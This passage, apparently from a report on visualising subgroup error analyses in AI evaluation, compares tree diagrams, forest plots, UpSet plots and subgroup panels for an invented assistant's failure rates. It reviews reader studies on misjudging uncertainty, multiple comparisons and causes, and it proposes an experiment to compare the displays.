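A panel for questions over 800 words doesn't show the result for questions of about 790 words. To avoid fixed cuts, Ballarini and colleagues recommend calculating the result for overlapping groups along a numeric covariate and plotting the results as a line. In their example, each group contains about 40 patients of similar age and shares about 30 of them with the next group.

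The assistant's results show why this would help:

| Length | Questions | Failed | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 700 words or fewer | 700 | 88 | 12.6% |
| 701 to 800 words | 50 | 12 | 24.0% |
| More than 800 words | 250 | 100 | 40.0% |

Questions just below the threshold already fail almost twice as often as shorter ones, so 800 words does not look like a clean boundary. The middle group is small, with an interval of 14% to 37%, so the plot should include a band showing the uncertainty. Ballarini and colleagues draw a narrower band, which is valid for a single point chosen in advance, and a wider one, which is meant to cover the whole line at once. The wider band is the right one for someone looking along the line for a problem.

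### Forest plots and combinations of covariates

A forest plot has one row for each subgroup. A square marks the estimate, a horizontal line shows its confidence interval, and a larger square means a larger group. A vertical line marks the overall result. Medical researchers use these plots to see whether a treatment works better for some patients than others, and the plots work equally well for error rates.

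Ballarini and colleagues judge subgroup graphics by whether they show the effect size, its uncertainty, the sample size and combinations of covariates, and whether they can handle many covariates. A forest plot meets all of these criteria except showing combinations of covariates. The review rates tree plots less favourably. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, not results from experiments with readers.

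People usually read a forest plot by checking whether each group's interval includes the overall result. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* uses this rule to identify differences worth investigating further. On fresh questions, the assistant's worst leaf had an interval of 34% to 56%, well above the original overall rate of 20%. But a long plot compares many groups, so it will usually contain some false alarms.

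The oncology study also counts a linear axis as a flaw in a plot of ratios. On a linear axis, a group that fails three times as often as the rest appears much further from 1 than a group that fails a third as often. A logarithmic axis puts both at the same distance from 1. Plots of error rates or lift in percentage points don't need a logarithmic axis.

To show combinations, Ballarini and colleagues adapt the UpSet plot, a chart for overlapping sets. Each row has a plus sign if the group must have a property, a minus sign if it must not, and a blank if the property can take either value. For the assistant, the rows would be:

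| Long | Non-English | Questions | Error rate |
|:---:|:---:|---:|---:|
| | | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| + | | 250 | 40.0% |
| − | | 750 | 13.3% |
| | + | 300 | 30.0% |
| | − | 700 | 15.7% |
| + | + | 80 | 60.0% |
| + | − | 170 | 30.6% |
| − | + | 220 | 19.1% |
| − | − | 530 | 10.9% |

The full plot would show each error rate as a point with an interval, and each group size as a bar. It would also include the 30% error rate for all non-English questions, which the three-leaf tree leaves out.

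Showing combinations of characteristics can reveal differences that a forest plot misses. Ballarini and colleagues analysed 475 patients from a prostate cancer trial. In the forest plot, the only subgroup whose interval excluded the overall treatment effect was patients whose cancer had spread to the bones. The adapted UpSet plot also suggested that the treatment might have harmed patients with a history of cardiovascular problems whose cancer had not spread to the bones. This finding was exploratory, so it would need checking in new data.

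The table's main drawback is its length. Two yes-or-no covariates produce nine rows, three produce 27 and six produce 729. Numeric covariates also need cuts before they can appear as plus or minus signs. A decision tree can help by choosing which covariates to include and suggesting where to cut the numeric ones.

Ballarini and colleagues warn that these plots do not adjust for multiple testing or for how the groups were selected, and suggest showing adjusted and unadjusted estimates together. For a tree, that would mean plotting the holdout error rate beside the original one.

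The table compares the designs in their usual forms:

| Display | Is a range extreme? | How do outcomes vary? | How uncertain is the result? | Can groups overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tree diagram | No | In some software | No | No |
| Microsoft's error tree | No | No | No | No |
| dtreeviz | Yes, at each split | Yes | No | No |
| *Tree-Values* diagram | No | No | Yes | No |
| visTree | Yes, with cuts merged | Yes | No | No |
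| Forest plot | No | No | Yes | Yes, but usually one covariate at a time |
| Adapted UpSet plot | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### A complete panel for the assistant's worst leaf

An evaluator can combine visTree's description of a group with a forest plot's intervals. The panel below uses the 1,000 fresh questions, of which 76 were long and non-English. Suppose that 154 of the other 924 failed, and that 90% of the trees refitted to resampled data cut length somewhere between 650 and 850 words:

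```
LONG NON-ENGLISH QUESTIONS

Language       Not English (30% of original questions)
Length         Over 800 words (longest 25% of original questions)
Cut range      650 to 850 words in 90% of refitted trees
Size           76 of 1,000 fresh questions

Error rate     0%        20%       40%       60%
This group                      |----o-----|     45% (34 of 76)
All others            |o-|                       17% (154 of 924)

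Lift           28 points (95% interval: 17 to 39)
Original data  60% (48 of 80), probably too high
Cause          Not tested
```

The subgroup's definition comes before the error rate because the rate means little without it. Each condition is shown with the share of the original questions that meet it, so the reader can see that neither condition is rare on its own. The cut range is next to the length because it applies only to the threshold. The 45% error rate was measured only for questions over 800 words, so an evaluator who moved the cut to 700 would have to recalculate it.

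The two error rates share an axis, so the reader can compare positions instead of shades of red. The comparison group is all the other fresh questions, as for lift. The display includes the original 60% because a reader may remember it from an earlier report and wonder why it changed.

The panel has no histogram because each question has only one pass/fail result. If the evaluator ran every question five times, the panel could also show how many questions failed each number of times, from zero to five. For a harm score, the panel should show the full distribution for both groups on the same scale, along with the share of responses that score above a severe level chosen in advance.

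## Do displays of subgroup outcomes prevent misreading?

Showing how outcomes vary within a subgroup probably makes readers less likely to exaggerate the difference between groups, but it doesn't help them tell a real subgroup from a chance one. For that, they need to see how uncertain the group's average is. Both conclusions come from the experiments closest to this question, which used other kinds of chart, not decision trees, so they can't show whether drawing a panel for each leaf works better than a tree diagram. Venkatasubramaniam and Wolfson's paper on visTree, which draws such panels, argues for the design but reports no test with readers.

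### How large a difference looks

People tend to overestimate the difference between two groups when a chart shows only how precise the averages are. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested this in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* with an imaginary game in which two players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied by far more than this 4-metre difference, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

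Every chart showed the two averages with bars around them. For some participants, the bars were 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty about an average. These extended only about a metre each way because they used 1,000 slides per boulder. Other participants saw 95% prediction intervals, which show where 95% of individual slides should fall and extended about 30 metres each way. The winner's prize was 250 game dollars:

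| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimated chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Average offer to rent it | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct offer is the extra 7% chance of winning multiplied by the prize. Prediction intervals brought people's answers much closer to the correct ones, but people still overestimated the benefit. Explaining both kinds of interval in the caption helped less. Among people who saw confidence intervals, it lowered the average offer from 80 to 72.

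In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues redrew the confidence intervals on an axis wide enough to show individual slides. The average offer was 70, compared with 88 on the original axis and 52 for prediction intervals. They also tested a much better boulder, which would win 76% of the time. People who saw confidence intervals estimated its chance of winning only 3 points higher than the weaker boulder's, partly because their estimates were already so high that they had little room to rise. People who saw prediction intervals put it 10 points higher.

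Experts make the same mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three further experiments on this confusion. The participants included data scientists, faculty and medical professionals, and the researchers recommend plotting the data, according to *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023).

Harm scores could mislead a safety team in the same way. Suppose 1,000 responses in one leaf have an average score of 2.4 out of 10, 1,000 other responses average 2.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.6. The confidence intervals for the averages would extend only 0.1 each way, so the groups would look clearly separate. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a random response from the leaf would score higher than a random response from the other group only 57% of the time. Histograms of the two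 groups would overlap by about 90%, which a reader could see at once.

visTree's histograms should help with this, although the program also marks each group's mean with a vertical line. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four ways of showing variation, each with and without the mean. Adding the mean slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. The effect was small, and readers of a subgroup panel usually need the mean, so this isn't a strong reason to remove the line.

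Histograms can't show overlap when the outcome is only pass or fail, but counts can serve a similar purpose. On the fresh questions, the invented assistant failed 34 of the 76 long non-English questions and 154 of the 924 others. For a random pair of questions, one from each group, the assistant would get both right or both wrong 54% of the time. A panel that shows both the 42 passes and the 34 failures should make readers less likely to conclude that the assistant can't answer long non-English questions at all.

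### Telling a real group from a chance one

Raw outcomes are much less useful when the reader has to decide whether a group's average is really different. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Odds and Insights* with 180 people, on a task similar to reading a page of subgroup panels. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 small charts at once. Each chart showed 20 of the 200 stores in a sales region, and participants had to decide whether the region's stores made a profit on average. The researchers generated the data so that about 70% of regions did not make a profit on average.

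Participants gained 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 for doing so wrongly. Calling a region unprofitable gained 10 points if it was right and lost 40 if it was wrong. With these rewards, a person should call a region profitable only if there is at least a 64% chance that it is. Each group of 60 people saw one kind of chart:

| Chart | Share of all regions wrongly called profitable | Participants who scored below a simple statistical test |
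|---|---:|---:|
| A dot for each store | About 25% | 80% |
| The mean with a 50% confidence interval | About 14% | 48% |
| A curve showing the uncertainty of the mean | About 12% | 35% |

The simple test treated each region separately and didn't correct for the number of regions. Even with the better charts, many of the regions that people called profitable were actually unprofitable (39% with intervals and 34% with curves). People who saw intervals or curves also missed more of the profitable regions than people who saw dots. They still scored more points, but might not have if the penalty for missing a profitable region had been larger.

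The dots are most like a visTree histogram, except that visTree also marks the mean. Most people who saw dots (39 of 60) said they had counted how many were above or below zero. Counting can give the wrong answer if a few stores have very large profits or losses. A reader who looked only at the tallest bar of a harm-score histogram could make a similar mistake about a group with a few severe responses.

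Readers should also demand stronger evidence as the number of charts grows, but only two of the 180 participants reported allowing for this from the start. False positives did not become less common when the number of charts rose from 12 to 20. Readers of a tree are in a worse position because they may see only three leaves when the program tried hundreds of cuts to find them.

People also report many false patterns when they explore data freely. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, simulated datasets so that they would know which patterns were real, and found that over 60% of the observations people reported were false. Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, a thesis that includes the same experiment, gives more detail. The 28 participants were students who had taken introductory statistics.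 They had up to 15 minutes to explore a dataset with bar charts, heatmaps and filters, and had to write down any reliable observations. On average, each person reported:

| | True | False |
|---|---:|---:|
| A pattern | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| No pattern | 1.25 | 0.04 |

Most of the patterns the students reported were false, although they were nearly always right when they reported no pattern. Being able to look at as many distributions as they liked did not prevent these errors. The high error rate is partly due to how rare real patterns were. Each dataset had 10 or 12 attributes, arranged in related pairs, so only about one in ten possible pairs was related. In an evaluation with more real differences, a smaller share of the reported patterns would probably be false.

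Testing the observations on new data removed many of the errors. Zgraggen and colleagues got similar results without new data by correcting for every comparison a person had made, including those they had not reported. Someone reading a finished tree cannot make that correction because they don't know which splits the program tried, so the evaluator has to account for the search before making the display.

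Adding an interval to a panel can make misreading worse if the interval comes from the data that built the tree. Such an interval is too narrow, so a reader who trusts it will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

### Reading causes into a chart

People often accept explanations that a chart doesn't support. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, showed people charts of differences between social groups, such as the wages of restaurant staff, and asked how much they agreed with possible explanations. Some explanations were personal, such as one group working harder, and others were external, such as one group working in more expensive restaurants. The charts contained no evidence for either kind, but in the first experiment 38% of participants agreed, on average, with the personal explanations they saw.

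People agreed with personal explanations more when the chart hid the variation within each group or showed only the uncertainty of the mean:

| Less visible variation | More visible variation | People | Extra agreement, out of 100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bar chart | A dot for each person | 329 | 7.1 |
| Mean only | Prediction interval | 302 | 7.3 |
| Mean only | A dot for each person | 294 | 5.1 (not significant) |
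| Confidence interval | Prediction interval | 281 | 5.1 |

These effects are small, and the type of chart did not significantly change agreement with external explanations. So showing the variation made people slightly less inclined to blame a group's members, but there is no sign that it made them more careful about causes in general. In a fourth experiment, with 266 people, whether the groups shown were the same size made no difference.

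The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is a subgroup defined by who wrote the prompts. If a model fails more often on prompts in a particular dialect, a reader might blame the way those people write, when the cause could be the training data or an unreliable judge. Showing how many of their prompts the model handled well might make readers less likely to blame the writers. The experiment is weaker evidence about subgroups defined by the type of question, such as long questions, because those subgroups don't involve stereotypes about people.

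Tree diagrams can also invite causal readings, since each branch appears to lead to the result below it. For example, the Microsoft article called an error tree's conditions the "main drivers" of errors. Neither a histogram nor an interval would correct that mistake. Stating directly that nobody has tested whether the conditions cause the errors might help, but Hofman and colleagues' experiment with captions suggests that readers can overlook a line of text.

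### Describing what a group has in common

Readers may also misjudge which examples a model fails on, especially if they see a set of failures without a rule that defines it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to study groups of images and describe where an object detector failed. The detector used ResNet-18, since replaced by newer models.

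Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, which both cluster images using information about the model's errors. For comparison, other groups contained random images the model got wrong. The researchers showed the 20 most typical images from each group and marked the errors in red. Each student wrote 12 descriptions, 180 in total.

The researchers then looked for new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 descriptions, of which 70 (51%) were correct:

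| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Groups from Domino and PlaneSpot looked more coherent than random errors, but coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods.

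Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures within a larger group that the model mostly handles well. For example, a method might show a reader 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza that are all errors, although the model correctly detects broccoli in hundreds of other pizza photographs. The description "broccoli on pizza" would fit all 20 images, but the reader would be wrong to conclude that the model usually fails on such photographs.

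Readers also described the same group differently. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot and all different for 30%.

A tree with readable covariates avoids much of this problem, because everyone can read the rule "non-English and over 800 words", and it selects the questions the assistant answered correctly as well as those it failed. But the problem returns when someone tries to explain the failures in a leaf. If 25 of the 34 failures in this group mentioned a date, dates might look like the cause until the reader noticed that 31 of the 42 correct answers mentioned one too. A panel of examples should therefore link to both passes and failures. Several of Johnson and colleagues' participants asked to see more images for a similar reason, and one wanted to check how good their description was.

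### From knowing about failures to making better decisions

People who know where a model fails don't necessarily get better results with it. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people about the weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have since replaced. The training did not make people more accurate at answering questions from the MMLU benchmark with the model's help.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, December 2025) argues that joint accuracy can hide an improvement. Someone may learn not to trust the model on statistics but still get the answer wrong because they don't know statistics. The paper reused the older study's questions and descriptions of failures but measured whether people could anticipate the model's errors. Twenty people said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, read the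 descriptions, and then judged the same questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 participants improved after the training, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (Cohen's d was 0.88). However, the study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same questions twice. The participants, doctoral students in language processing and their friends, may have understood the task better than typical users. Stringham and colleagues did not measure joint accuracy, so their study doesn't show that the training led to better answers.

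The training helped in some subjects and hurt in others. People's accuracy in predicting the model's errors rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions to questions that did not fit them.

The exact thresholds are worth keeping somewhere, even if a panel gives more prominence to percentiles. Two colleagues might disagree about whether a question is "long", but a program can check whether it has more than 800 words.

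### What panels gain and lose

The best argument for panels is that they can show the spread of graded outcomes, which tree diagrams often omit. They may also draw attention away from exact cuts by showing each condition as a range. Readers adapt to what a chart makes easy. In Sarma and colleagues' experiment, 28 of the 60 people who saw curves said they had judged how much of the curve fell below zero or another value, while eight of the 60 who saw intervals had simply checked whether the interval crossed such a value. A threshold printed on a branch might encourage the same yes-or-no reading, and a band showing the range of cuts across refitted trees might discourage it. The experiment didn't test tree thresholds, so this is only a plausible extension of its result.

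However, separate panels hide how the leaves are related. With the assistant's four groups, a reader might want to know whether language matters more for long questions. A tree that splits on length first puts the two long groups next to each other, and does the same for the two short groups. In a grid of panels, the reader has to find and pair them. But the same tree separates the two non-English groups, so it is no better than the panels for finding the overall error rate on non-English questions. Adding a small table of error rates by length and language avoids both problems.

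Much of the disagreement is about content rather than layout. An evaluator can include or omit a histogram or an interval in either a panel or the leaf of a tree diagram. If a panel with an interval worked better than a bare tree diagram, the interval might explain the whole difference.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair experiment would test layout and uncertainty separately. Researchers could simulate 16 evaluations of a model, each with known error rates or harm scores. Four would have no real subgroups, four would have one strong subgroup, four would have failures that rise gradually with length, and four would have a problem that spans two branches. Half of each set would use pass/fail outcomes and half would use harm scores, because a histogram shows much more about harm scores than about pass/fail outcomes.

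The researchers would fit a tree to each evaluation and measure its leaves on a holdout set. They would then randomly assign each participant to one of four displays:

| | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree diagram** | Rules, group sizes and outcomes | The same, plus intervals and the range of cuts |
| **Subgroup panels** | Rules, group sizes and outcomes | The same, plus intervals and the range of cuts |

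All four displays should show the same outcomes, including histograms for the harm scores. Otherwise, the researchers could not tell whether the layout or the extra information had helped people. A later experiment could remove the histograms to measure their effect.

Participants would answer questions that expose different misreadings. For a tree fitted to pass/fail outcomes, these might be:

| Question | What it would measure |
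|---|---|
| Which leaves truly fail at least 10 points more often than the other questions? | False claims and missed groups |
| How many of the next 100 questions in this leaf will fail? | Exaggerated error rates |
| How different are the error rates at 790 and 810 words? | Treating the threshold as a sharp boundary |
| Does the model fail more often on non-English questions overall? | Missing a problem that spans several leaves |
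| Would shortening the questions reduce failures? | Causal claims, since the right answer is "can't tell" |
| Which two leaves should the team investigate first? | Quality of decisions |

False claims and missed groups need to be scored together, because a display can reduce one simply by making people more or less cautious. Suppose that people using one display find 80% of the real groups and wrongly report 40% of the false ones, while people using another find 60% and wrongly report 20%. A standard measure of discrimination is

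d′ = z(share of real groups found) − z(share of false groups reported)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Both displays have a d′ of about 1.1. People using the second display make fewer false claims, but they are no better at telling real groups from false ones.

The decision score should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a team with little time, investigating a false subgroup may be the worse mistake, while for a team checking for dangerous responses, missing a real one may be worse. The researchers could pay participants under scoring rules that match each team's priorities, since a display that suits the first team might not suit the second.

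The experiment would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in false claims between panels and tree diagrams, assuming participants' rates of false claims have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It would need about 2,000 to have the same chance of detecting whether showing uncertainty reduces false claims by 5 points more in panels than in tree diagrams. That many AI evaluators would be hard to recruit, so the researchers could use a large general sample and repeat the main comparison with a smaller group of evaluators.

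If panels improved d′ and decisions whether or not uncertainty was shown, evaluators would have good reason to prefer them. If the intervals and cut ranges helped equally in both layouts and the layout made little difference, a team could keep its tree diagrams and work on better holdout estimates. If panels helped people judge individual leaves but made them miss problems that span several, the next test should combine the panels with a list of error rates for each covariate.
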